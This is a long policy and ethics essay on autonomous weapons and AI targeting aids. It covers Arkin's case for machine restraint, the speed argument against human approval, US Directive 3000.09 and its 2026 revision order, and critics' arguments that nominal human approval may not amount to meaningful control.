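The best-known moral argument for autonomous weapons comes from *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 paper by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin thinks machines could behave better in war than soldiers actually do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on American troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat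 civilians as those with low levels.

Arkin expects machines to have several advantages over soldiers, the most important being that a machine does not have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure in an orchard at dusk carrying something long on one shoulder may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait until it was clear whether the object was a rake or a rocket launcher, and if it waited too long, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier. A machine also would not act out of anger or revenge, and it could carry sensors that see through walls and combine information from many sources faster than a person can.

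A robot might also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a probable factor when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report abuses, and its presence might discourage soldiers from committing them.

Arkin doubts that remote operators would show the same patience, even though they are not in danger either. Distance can produce "numbed killing", in which operators lose the sense that their targets are human, and he points to documented abuses of Predator and Reaper drones with a human operator directly in charge.

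Arkin's later essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* goes further, arguing that if robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, there might be a moral duty to use them, much as Human Rights Watch had argued for using precision-guided munitions in cities. Arkin acknowledges that no such robot exists. The research, which the US Army Research Office helped to fund, had produced a prototype tested in simulation, but engineers still had to find ways for a machine to tell combatants from civilians and to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering.

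The Surgeon General's figures support the claim that soldiers often fail, but they cannot confirm the forecast that a machine would succeed. A machine's lack of anger also would not prevent crimes that people commit without anger. Arkin's own list of reasons why forces kill civilians includes strategic usefulness and punishment. A robot would carry out a commander's plan to punish a village unless its designers had enabled it to refuse, and Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse.

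### The cost of waiting

Suppose a rocket launcher fires and drives away three minutes later. Software finds it in 30 seconds, and a shell takes a minute to arrive. If an officer takes two minutes to approve the shot, the shell lands half a minute after the launcher has gone. An enemy with the same equipment but no approval step hits its target after 90 seconds. Over hundreds of duels, this difference could determine which side still has artillery at the end of the month.

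The argument assumes that many targets are fleeting, that human approval takes up much of the available time, and that the extra hits are worth the extra mistakes. It also assumes that the enemy will not wait for human approval, which makes the argument hard for any one government to resist. A government might prefer that both sides keep the approval step, but still drop its own because it fears that the other side already has.

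Tollast and colleagues often heard a version of this argument from practitioners they interviewed, who said that Britain's and NATO's enemies do not feel bound by the rules, so safeguards that slow one's own side create an unacceptable risk. The RUSI researchers are more sceptical about what speed achieves. They point out that the US-Israeli war with Iran and Israel's war in Gaza involved targeting of historic speed and scale, and that neither had yet produced what they would call a strategic victory. This is a fair warning about how wars are won, but it does not refute the argument about the artillery duel.

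### From decision aids to attacks without approval

All four arguments support decision aids first. Suppose analysts need 40 minutes to find the launcher and an officer needs two minutes to approve the strike. Removing the approval step would save only two minutes, while software that cut the search to one minute would save 39. The software would also free analysts for other work and reduce the need for scouts, and it might detect the family in the farmhouse. It would be much easier to accept because a person would still decide whether to attack.

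Once the army has the decision aid, approval takes up two of the three minutes the process takes. The argument for buying it to save time is then also an argument for removing the approval step.

The argument about danger changes in a similar way. If a drone can fly and search alone, its crew may be staying near the front and transmitting only so that someone can approve an attack. Removing the approval step would then allow the crew to leave.

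The manpower argument supports this last move less than it seems to. In the earlier example of an operator approving drones' requests, one person could properly check the requests of at most six drones, so giving each operator ten means skipping some checks. But with two support staff per drone, a force of 100 drones needs 217 people at six drones per operator and 210 at ten, so giving up proper checks would save seven people. The saving matters only if there are very few support staff or each operator runs dozens of drones.

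Arkin's argument also applies better to the earlier steps than to the last one. If a person can only approve or refuse attacks that software proposes, a mistaken attack happens only when both are wrong. Refusing good targets may reduce military effect, but it cannot add to the software's mistaken attacks. If machines are better at sparing civilians, a military could let them block attacks that soldiers want to make and still require human approval.

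Supporters can still reply that approval takes time, during which conditions may change. A road that was empty when the software proposed a strike may be full of refugees by the time an officer approves it. A weapon that checks the road in its last second could then be safer than one that relies on an earlier human decision. Borsari quotes the philosopher Jovana Davidovic, who holds that "any moral difference arises from empirical fact about what works better", not from how far the operator is from the final decision. On this view, the approval step is justified only if it prevents mistakes.

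### Who is acting on these arguments

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces, and that Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that forces need a system built for rapid adaptation. The plan therefore links buying equipment with using it in operations, so that soldiers, engineers and companies can modify the equipment together.

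In early December, the command did not yet have a permanent commander or the legislation it needs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo from the leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command. They planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command partly operational by 1 October 2027. They wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will also create its own component.

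Despite the command's name, its approved mission is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. That mission draws on the arguments about manpower and cost, and does not determine whether a person must approve each attack.

Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web, a set of linked services that will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The government has promised it more than £1 billion, with a first version due in 2026 and delivery in 2027. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* quotes the aim of operating "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries". *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, from the campaign group Drone Wars, says the army's contribution, Project ASGARD, is meant to help make the army "ten times more lethal".

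British officials have described the human role in different ways. The UK government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, written for potential suppliers, tells them to "assume automation; prove trust", but also requires that humans remain in the loop and that software support their decisions, not make them. Slides for an industry event in March 2026, which Tollast and colleagues obtained, used the phrase "automation by default, human by exception" and said that legal and ethical checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that checks inherently slow things down because they are extra steps. "Automation by default" might cover only routine work, such as moving data between systems, so the phrase does not prove that anyone plans to drop human approval of attacks. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the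 UK does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons.

Ukraine's government has built a digital battlefield system called DELTA, which includes a module that helps units plan and direct fire. According to POST, the country's digital ministry said that DELTA supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. In Operation Spiderweb, software gave the drones some independence in flight, but people had chosen the targets. Ukraine's practice is therefore good evidence of support for decision aids and partial autonomy, but weaker evidence of support for letting weapons choose targets.

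Manufacturers such as Anduril and Palantir also argue for giving these systems more independence, and they profit when governments agree. Anduril's co-founder, Palmer Luckey, was a guest at Hegseth's speech. Hegseth named Luckey and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI as co-directors of Project Meridian, which is to identify the technologies American forces should master next. Both will advise on needs their own companies might supply.

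### Where supporters disagree

Many supporters of greater independence are most comfortable with it in defence, because reaction times are short and an incoming missile has no one aboard. An attacker can often choose when to strike, which leaves time for human approval, and sends the weapon into places where its own side knows less about who is present.

Borsari nevertheless accepts some offensive uses, including attacks on air defences, combat between aircraft, and precise strikes on forces behind the enemy's front line. In Borsari's view, these uses all have plenty of reliable training data, a clearer difference between military and civilian objects, and a limited risk to bystanders. Borsari's test depends on how recognisable the target is and what surrounds it, so a defensive weapon in a crowded city could fail it.

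Other supporters would let autonomous weapons attack equipment but not people. An air-defence radar remains a military object whoever is standing beside it, while a person in a field may be a farmer, a soldier or a soldier trying to surrender. Software can identify the radar from its signal, but it would have to interpret the person's behaviour to tell which of these they are. The restriction would still leave some people at risk, because tanks and aircraft have crews, and a weapon that can identify a tank may not detect that its crew is surrendering.

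Arkin would not rule out using autonomous weapons to attack people. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin suggests using them for missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter like Korea's demilitarised zone. Arkin's safeguard is "bounded morality", which requires the machine to meet moral standards only in the specific situations it was designed for. Arkin also recommends limiting such weapons to high-intensity wars between states and using them alongside soldiers. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher critical of autonomous weapons, accepts in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for them is stronger in narrowly restricted settings.

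Supporters also disagree about timing. Hegseth wants rapid adoption of autonomous and robotic systems in general. Arkin backed a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards, but doubted that anyone could enforce a permanent ban.

Defenders of autonomous weapons also disagree about what would justify them. Arkin defends them on the grounds that fewer civilians would die. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, also defend their use, but they argue from the rights that just war theory gives to individuals, which nobody may override simply because doing so would benefit others. If a weapon halved civilian deaths overall but put one village in greater danger, Arkin's argument would support using it, but someone who reasons from rights would first have to show that it did not wrong the villagers.

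## The view that the line lies at the choice of target

A simple way to separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones is by who chose the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person chose the particular tank or ship, however much software helps to fly the weapon, follow the target and steer the final dive. It is autonomous if the machine chose the target, even if someone launched the weapon deliberately and could still call it back.

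This line has practical advantages. Choosing a target is a single act that an officer can log with a time and a set of coordinates, while "control" comes in degrees. The line also allows engineers to automate most of an attack, as they did with the Molniya.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US military has used a version of this line since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. The latest public text of the directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

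### The directive's three categories

The directive distinguishes autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons whose design lets an operator stop an attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still search for possible targets, identify them, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide the munition. The category therefore covers everything from flagging an object to attacking on approval, provided that the software is part of a weapon.

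Some homing missiles are harder to classify because they switch on their seekers only after launch and then attack whatever suitable object they find. In a mechanical sense, such a missile makes the final choice. The directive still classes it as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that maximize the probability that only the selected target will be in view when the seeker switches on. A crew might meet this condition by firing at a destroyer that is alone in a bay. If the same crew fired the same missile into a busy strait, hoping that a destroyer was there, nobody would have selected the ship that the missile hit. The missile's category can therefore depend on the crew's knowledge and tactics, and the directive sets no minimum probability for the crew to reach.

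A dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was about how its users had operated it. According to Just Security, a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Libyan government forces using the drone against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

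The rule is stricter for weapons that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, such as the Patriot. When officials decide whether such a weapon needs special approval, they treat it as autonomous, whichever mode is in use. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the 2023 revision made this explicit. But the rule covers only modes in which the military intends the weapon to act autonomously. A drone that could choose its own targets may still count as semi-autonomous if policy does not allow it to.

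### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive's categories determine how much scrutiny a weapon gets, not whether the military may have it. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has to pass realistic testing and a legal review, and its operators need training. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter operational use.

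| Weapon | Needs senior approval? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a staffed base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and aimed only at equipment | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and aimed only at equipment | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic means such as jamming against equipment | No |
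| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They have to verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the area and period its commander intends, and that if it can't, it will stop or request an operator's input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

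In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials examine results instead of plans. The weapon must have performed reliably in realistic tests, and trained operators must find its controls easy to understand. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews if the military need is urgent.

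These rules also apply to upgrades. If a software update lets a semi-autonomous munition choose its own targets, the munition counts as a new autonomous weapon and needs both approvals unless an exemption applies. Switching from attacking on approval to attacking unless vetoed can therefore require both approvals, even though it is a small engineering step. An autonomous weapon that already has approval needs it again if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it substantially outside what officials approved. Scharre calls this 2023 addition "particularly consequential".

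It is harder to apply to machine learning. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain that armed forces have good reason to retrain software on recent data from the war zone. But even small changes to the data can alter the software's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. Officials may therefore have to decide whether an update is substantial before they know what it has changed. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development.

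The exemptions for defensive weapons are broader than they look. The 2012 directive exempted an operator-supervised weapon only if people at the same location could physically shut it down when it malfunctioned. Scharre points out that the 2023 version dropped this condition, so a base can now rely on a weapon that operators supervise over a network. Exempt weapons may attack only "materiel", meaning equipment, not people. But Scharre counts aircraft as equipment, and an aircraft may have a crew. The exemption for defending bases therefore seems to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, like the one that shot down the American F/A-18 in 2003.

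Little public evidence shows how strictly officials apply the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to Breaking Defense. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, still knew of none that had.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report in which a congressional watchdog found that military AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The directive's safeguards depend partly on such guidance, because it requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's AI principles and responsible-AI strategy.

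### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

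In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) argues that the directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, and that a commander can make that decision when sending out the weapon. Many people take the phrase to mean that a person must approve each attack, which he calls a myth. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and he says its drafters left out the words "human in the loop" on purpose. The directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or limit research, prototypes or experiments.

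Horowitz begins with the Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980. A human normally controls it directly. If more missiles approach than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode. The commander who authorised the gun's use and the operator who switched modes have both exercised judgment, although nobody approves the individual shots.

Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile for use where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force, and a pilot launches the missile. The missile then uses computer vision to look for a target, and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz sees the human decisions as the same as those in launching an existing radar-guided missile, with a smarter seeker as the only difference. A more distant example is an uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to hunt enemy bombers. The aircraft would identify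 the bombers and fire by itself, and the commander would be responsible for what it did.

Horowitz doesn't think this works equally well everywhere. An autonomous tank would encounter so many kinds of object that it would probably need close supervision and a narrow mission. Ships and aircraft are easier for software to recognise than individual combatants. Horowitz would nevertheless stop using the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop for these weapons, because they suggest continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not receive. Nuclear weapons are an exception. A 2022 US policy review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using them.

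Horowitz is right about the text. In the bomber example, the machine chooses which bomber to attack, while the commander is responsible for the attack. The "loop" language tends to merge the question of who chooses the target with the question of who is responsible. Someone who uses the choice of target only to classify weapons can accept both statements about the example. But the directive doesn't guarantee that a person will choose every target, because officials can approve weapons that choose targets themselves.

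Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, also describes it as essentially an instruction to parts of the Pentagon about what they must do when they build or buy such weapons, rather than a ban. Its stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to attack. A weapon that chooses its own targets can meet this aim if it reliably chooses the kind its commander intended.

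Just Security reads the directive more strictly, to mean that the United States does not currently authorise deploying offensive autonomous weapons. Horowitz's reading fits the text better, because the directive does not approve any such weapon in advance but sets out how one could be approved.

### When a tank formation scatters

The hardest term in the directive, "specific target group", lets an operator select several targets at once, such as a particular formation of tanks, without pointing to each one. The glossary excludes general classes of targets and specific types, such as a particular model of tank, from the term. An operator may therefore select "those ten tanks by the river" but not "any T-72" if the weapon is to remain semi-autonomous.

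Noah Tan tests the term in the Just Security article with an example. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover. Tan asks whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Such a search would arguably break the connection to the commander's original judgment. If the swarm then made an unlawful attack, it would be unclear whether the commander was responsible.

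The commander's choice of target does not end just because the tanks scatter. The formation no longer exists, but the commander presumably wanted to destroy the tanks, however they were arranged. If a reconnaissance drone followed each tank to its hiding place, the swarm could still attack exactly the vehicles the commander selected.

Losing track of the tanks is more serious. Once nobody can tell which vehicles belonged to the formation, the swarm can search only for tanks in general. Its orders and software may be unchanged, but it is now attacking a type of target, which the glossary excludes. The human's choice no longer covers the attack once the swarm would accept a tank that nobody selected.

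How much this matters depends on the delay. If tanks travel at speed *v* and nobody has seen them for a time *t*, they could be anywhere within *vt* of where they were last seen, an area of π(*vt*)². Suppose the formation has ten tanks, they can move at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction, and the surrounding land contains one other tank for every 20 square kilometres.

| Minutes since last sighting | Area to search (km²) | Other tanks in that area | Share of tanks that the commander selected |
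|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 79 | 4 | 72% |
| 20 | 314 | 16 | 39% |

The figures are invented, but doubling the delay always quadruples the area. After two minutes, a swarm that attacked any tank it found would almost always hit one the commander had selected, much like the missile fired at the lone destroyer. After 20 minutes, most of the tanks in the search area would be ones nobody had selected. They might be lawful targets too, but a machine would have chosen any that were hit.

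The directive offers some guidance for such cases. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the period, area and other limits that its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A swarm sent against one formation should therefore turn back or request operator input when it can't find that formation. This works only if someone has described the formation precisely enough for the software to detect that the formation is missing. If the enemy is jamming the link, the swarm can't get operator input, so it has to turn back.

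### Whether limits preserve the choice

Defenders of the line have a good answer to Tan's example, which is that a commander who sets tight enough limits on area, time and target type has still chosen the targets. The commander might allow the swarm to attack only one model of tank, within a kilometre of the last sighting, for five minutes. If reliable intelligence shows that no other tanks of that model are nearby, the order covers only the ten tanks in the selected formation, even though it names a type of target.

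The directive already requires some of these limits. The 2012 version limited only how long an attack could last, and the 2023 version added geographic and other limits. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". Horowitz's examples depend on similar limits, since the commander sends the aircraft to a particular war zone to attack a particular kind of target.

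The argument is convincing as long as the commander has good reason to know what is inside the limits. It weakens as the area and period grow. A commander who lets the swarm search 300 square kilometres for three hours has accepted a certain risk of mistakes and can be held responsible for accepting it, but has not chosen the tanks. Both orders contain an area, a period and a type of target, so limits alone do not establish that a person made the choice. That depends on how many objects within the limits could match and how much the commander knew about those objects.

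Supporters of the line could therefore concede that a swarm able to search for lost tanks by type is an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could still develop and use the swarm, but would first have to put it through the two senior reviews. A short amendment to the directive could resolve most of the difficulty in Tan's example by stating that a selection lapses when the force can no longer distinguish the selected targets from others of the same type. Officials would still have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, as they already do with homing missiles.

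### The order to revise the directive

The Pentagon has had an opportunity to make such a change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that to keep up with technology. The yearly review is also meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

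The memorandum as a whole aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reports that the memorandum revoked guardrails from the Biden administration and set terms for contracts with AI companies. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who worried about the pace. He asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would prevent a "compressed" rewrite from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from the same month, would write a policy on autonomous weapons into law.

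The deadline passed, and by early December there was no public sign of an updated directive. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as current policy and its revision as a proposed remedy for slow procurement. Vincent's 2 December article on the Pentagon's plans for its Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention a new version. The department could still have finished the revision on time without publishing it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules may stay secret. The 2023 definitions therefore remain the latest that outsiders can examine, and any changes to "specific target group" are unknown.

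### Decision aids under the directive

The 2023 text of the directive mostly leaves out decision aids, because it does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Whether it covers a function can therefore depend on which system performs it. If software built into a drone points out possible targets to the operator, the directive covers it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but it does not cover similar software that points out targets on an analyst's screen.

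Palantir says Maven can now connect the screen to a launcher, and that connection makes the answer less certain. Whether the software is then part of a "weapon system" depends on a definition that the directive leaves to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

CSIS would treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would bring the most influential software under the directive even if a different company built the missile. But the definition would need limits, or it could also cover maps and databases that people use when planning attacks.

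Extending the directive to decision aids would not by itself make them autonomous weapons, because the distinction depends on who selects the target. Under the directive's categories, an officer who looks at an AI agent's proposal for three seconds and presses "approve" has selected the target, even if the agent had already ruled out all but one hiding place.

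## The view that human approval may not amount to human control

Critics of treating human approval as the dividing line care less that an officer pressed "approve" than whether the officer could have refused. They argue that an officer who has no time to review the software's proposal, no other information, or no real authority to reject it is carrying out the software's decision, even if the system is officially advisory.

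Many of these critics want armed forces to keep meaningful human control, which requires people to understand and be able to direct each use of force. The term has no agreed definition. The British campaign group Article 36 was using it by 2013 to distinguish real control over autonomous weapons from nominal control, and several authors now apply the same idea to decision aids.

### How approval becomes a formality

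Bode (2026), a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, uses the term "nominal human control" for cases where people appear to perform legal and safety checks but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so.

Time is the most obvious shortage. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised this problem at a Washington hearing in September. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish shortages that the situation imposes from those that commanders create.

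Their example of an imposed shortage of time is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Supporters hope that AI will detect launches sooner and give leaders longer to think. But people would still have to check each alarm, because even a system with an excellent average record can raise a false one, and acting on it could start a nuclear war.

Faster software gives people more time to decide only if checking its output takes less time than the software saved. In a hypothetical attack, a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and analysts need five minutes to confirm the launch, which leaves leaders 20 minutes to decide. If AI raises the alarm after one minute but people need six more to verify it, leaders have only 18.

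Reviewers run short of time when commanders expect them to keep up with the software. Amoroso and colleagues cite reports that Israeli personnel vetting AI-generated targets in Gaza felt judged by how many targets they produced. This kind of time shortage is easier to remedy, because a commander can ask for fewer targets.

Reviewers can also lack information when they have plenty of time, because a decision aid influences what they look at. Amoroso and colleagues suggest this happens because people tend to build a story from what they can see, neglect what is missing and stay close to the first answer they get. An officer who reads "rocket launcher, 91%" will look for a launcher in the picture and may never ask what else has that shape. Psychologists have studied these habits in other settings, and the habits plausibly affect people who review targets too, but Amoroso and colleagues did not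 test this.

A lack of authority is harder to spot, because the officer may have formal power to refuse but good reasons not to use it. Amoroso and colleagues argue that an officer who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong can expect personal blame, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. If the officer rejects the truck in the orchard as a target and it fires on the town that night, everyone will know that the officer decided not to strike it.

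Weak human control over weapons predates today's AI. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) traces it to air-defence systems of the 1960s and later. Their designers turned operators into supervisors who had nothing to do for long periods and then only seconds to act. Loitering munitions added a delay between launch and attack. The anti-personnel models Bode examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours. In Bode's view, decades of practice made this level of control seem normal, though no government decided it was enough.

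The air-defence part of this argument draws on the mistaken shooting of five aircraft: three airliners and the two friendly aircraft that Patriot units hit in 2003. Because all five cases are failures, they show how control can fail but not how often operators in the same position prevented a mistaken shooting.

### Whether decision aids need the same rules

The critics largely agree about the problem but disagree about whether to regulate decision aids in the same way as autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross treats the two differently. It objects to autonomous weapons because their users cannot determine in advance who or what the weapons will strike, or exactly when and where (ICRC, 2026). It wants binding international rules for these weapons, including a ban on those that target people.

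The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* makes preliminary recommendations on decision aids. Under these recommendations, states should review the legality of any aid that forms part of a weapon or of the way a force uses a weapon, and repeat the review when the aid changes or is put to a new use. Forces should also use an aid only for tasks and settings in which they have tested it.

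The ICRC would also rule out using decision aids in the command and control of nuclear weapons, and using them to feed target profiles or recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. Under the second restriction, an analyst could still consult a ranked list of suspected fighters, but nobody could load that list into drones that autonomously attack the people on it.

Within these limits, the ICRC expects some decision aids to protect civilians. They could track where civilians are, recognise emblems such as the red cross, or help planners choose a less destructive weapon. Zhou, a Red Cross legal adviser, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, think AI suits tasks with a clear mathematical goal, such as choosing a weapon or positioning forces, but not legal judgments that depend on context.

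Bode and her colleague Anna Nadibaidze apply the idea of human agency to both decision aids and autonomous weapons. In *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, Nadibaidze argues that having a person present does not guarantee that they exercise judgment, and that users need time and space to deliberate. She also notes that people can trust software too little as well as too much, so a high rate of refusals would not prove that they were exercising judgment.

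The two researchers prepared the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), which recommends practices for designers, buyers, trainers and users. It does not give separate recommendations for autonomous weapons and decision aids. The advice comes from 49 participants with technical, military, legal and political backgrounds, so it reflects informed opinion rather than trial results.

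Amoroso and colleagues go further than the Red Cross. They adapt its 2021 conditions for human control over autonomous weapons to decision aids, and want a treaty to make them binding, or national doctrine if states cannot agree on a treaty. Guyot and Moyes (2026) take the strictest position in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for Article 36. They want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules exist. They argue that benefits to civilians in imagined scenarios should not outweigh the harm that people have suffered in actual wars.

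Identical rules for autonomous weapons and decision aids would fit badly. A limit on search time makes sense for a loitering munition but would achieve little for a program that sorts photographs. Conditions on what the human user knows and can do apply more easily to both. Halting the use of decision aids would prevent mistakes that begin with a bad recommendation, but would also remove any recommendations better than those analysts make unaided.

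### What an approval screen would need

The AutoPractices Project defines human agency as three capacities: to understand a system and foresee its effects in the relevant setting, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can change how the system is used. Amoroso and colleagues say users should be able to assess whether the software has perceived the scene correctly, reach a considered view of its advice, estimate the real effects of following that advice, and filter the software's output.

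Imagine an officer whose screen shows a dot in the orchard, a label, a proposed weapon and a 20-second countdown. The officer can approve or reject. This is how the screen would have to change:

| What the officer must judge | Original screen | What the officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a rocket launcher? | "Rocket launcher, 91%" | The images, the features behind the label, and evidence from a separate source |
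| How reliable is the label? | Nothing | Past results in similar terrain and the known limits of testing |
| Is it still there? | A dot on a map | The time of the last sighting and a way to request another look |
| Who else might be hurt? | "Civilians: 0" | The source and age of the count, and any areas that no sensor has covered |
| Should we attack? | Approve or reject in 20 seconds | Other weapons, the option to wait, and time to compare them |
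| What follows a refusal? | A lower score for the shift | A record of the reason that reaches commanders and developers |

Most of these changes follow from the conditions the authors set. The ICRC wants users to understand how inputs lead to outputs and how recent the data are, and wants developers to record the limits of their tests. Zhou and Greipl recommend checking outputs against another source. Amoroso and colleagues want the software to slow people down before high-stakes decisions. Bode wants users to be able to challenge outputs and report their concerns to the system's developers.

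Suppose the "launcher" is the farmer's lorry carrying irrigation pipes. The original screen gives the officer no reason to doubt the label, but the revised one shows that the picture was taken at dusk, that the label depends on a row of long tubes, and that nobody has intercepted military radio traffic nearby. The officer asks for another look, and a drone finds the pipes. The recorded refusal gives the developers an example of a mistake they can correct.

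The separate source has to be independent of the first program. If another program based its report on the first program's label, the two will agree even when both are wrong. The ICRC warns that one system's error can spread through a whole planning process in this way.

More information also takes longer to read, and the ICRC cautions against overwhelming users with it. If the revised screen raised the time for a proper check from 20 seconds to 60, an operator whose drones each send a request every two minutes could handle only two drones instead of six. Real control therefore reduces the manpower savings that supporters of autonomy hope for.

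A well-designed interface would also fail if the people around it discouraged its use, for example if a commander would not accept the delay when an officer pressed "wait". Amoroso and colleagues want a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches scepticism about the software as well as how to operate it.

### Who answers for a mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and asks who that would be when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers may have warned about its limits and could not predict everything it would do. The commander's orders did not determine which target it chose. Punishing the machine would make no sense. If none of them can fairly be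 blamed, there is a responsibility gap, and Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

A decision aid may not avoid this gap, even though a person approved the attack. The officer with the original screen did not know about the pipes and could not have discovered them in 20 seconds, so blaming that officer may be as unfair as blaming the commander in Sparrow's argument.

Organisations may blame the officer anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. An approval button could therefore expose the officer to blame without being a useful check on the system.

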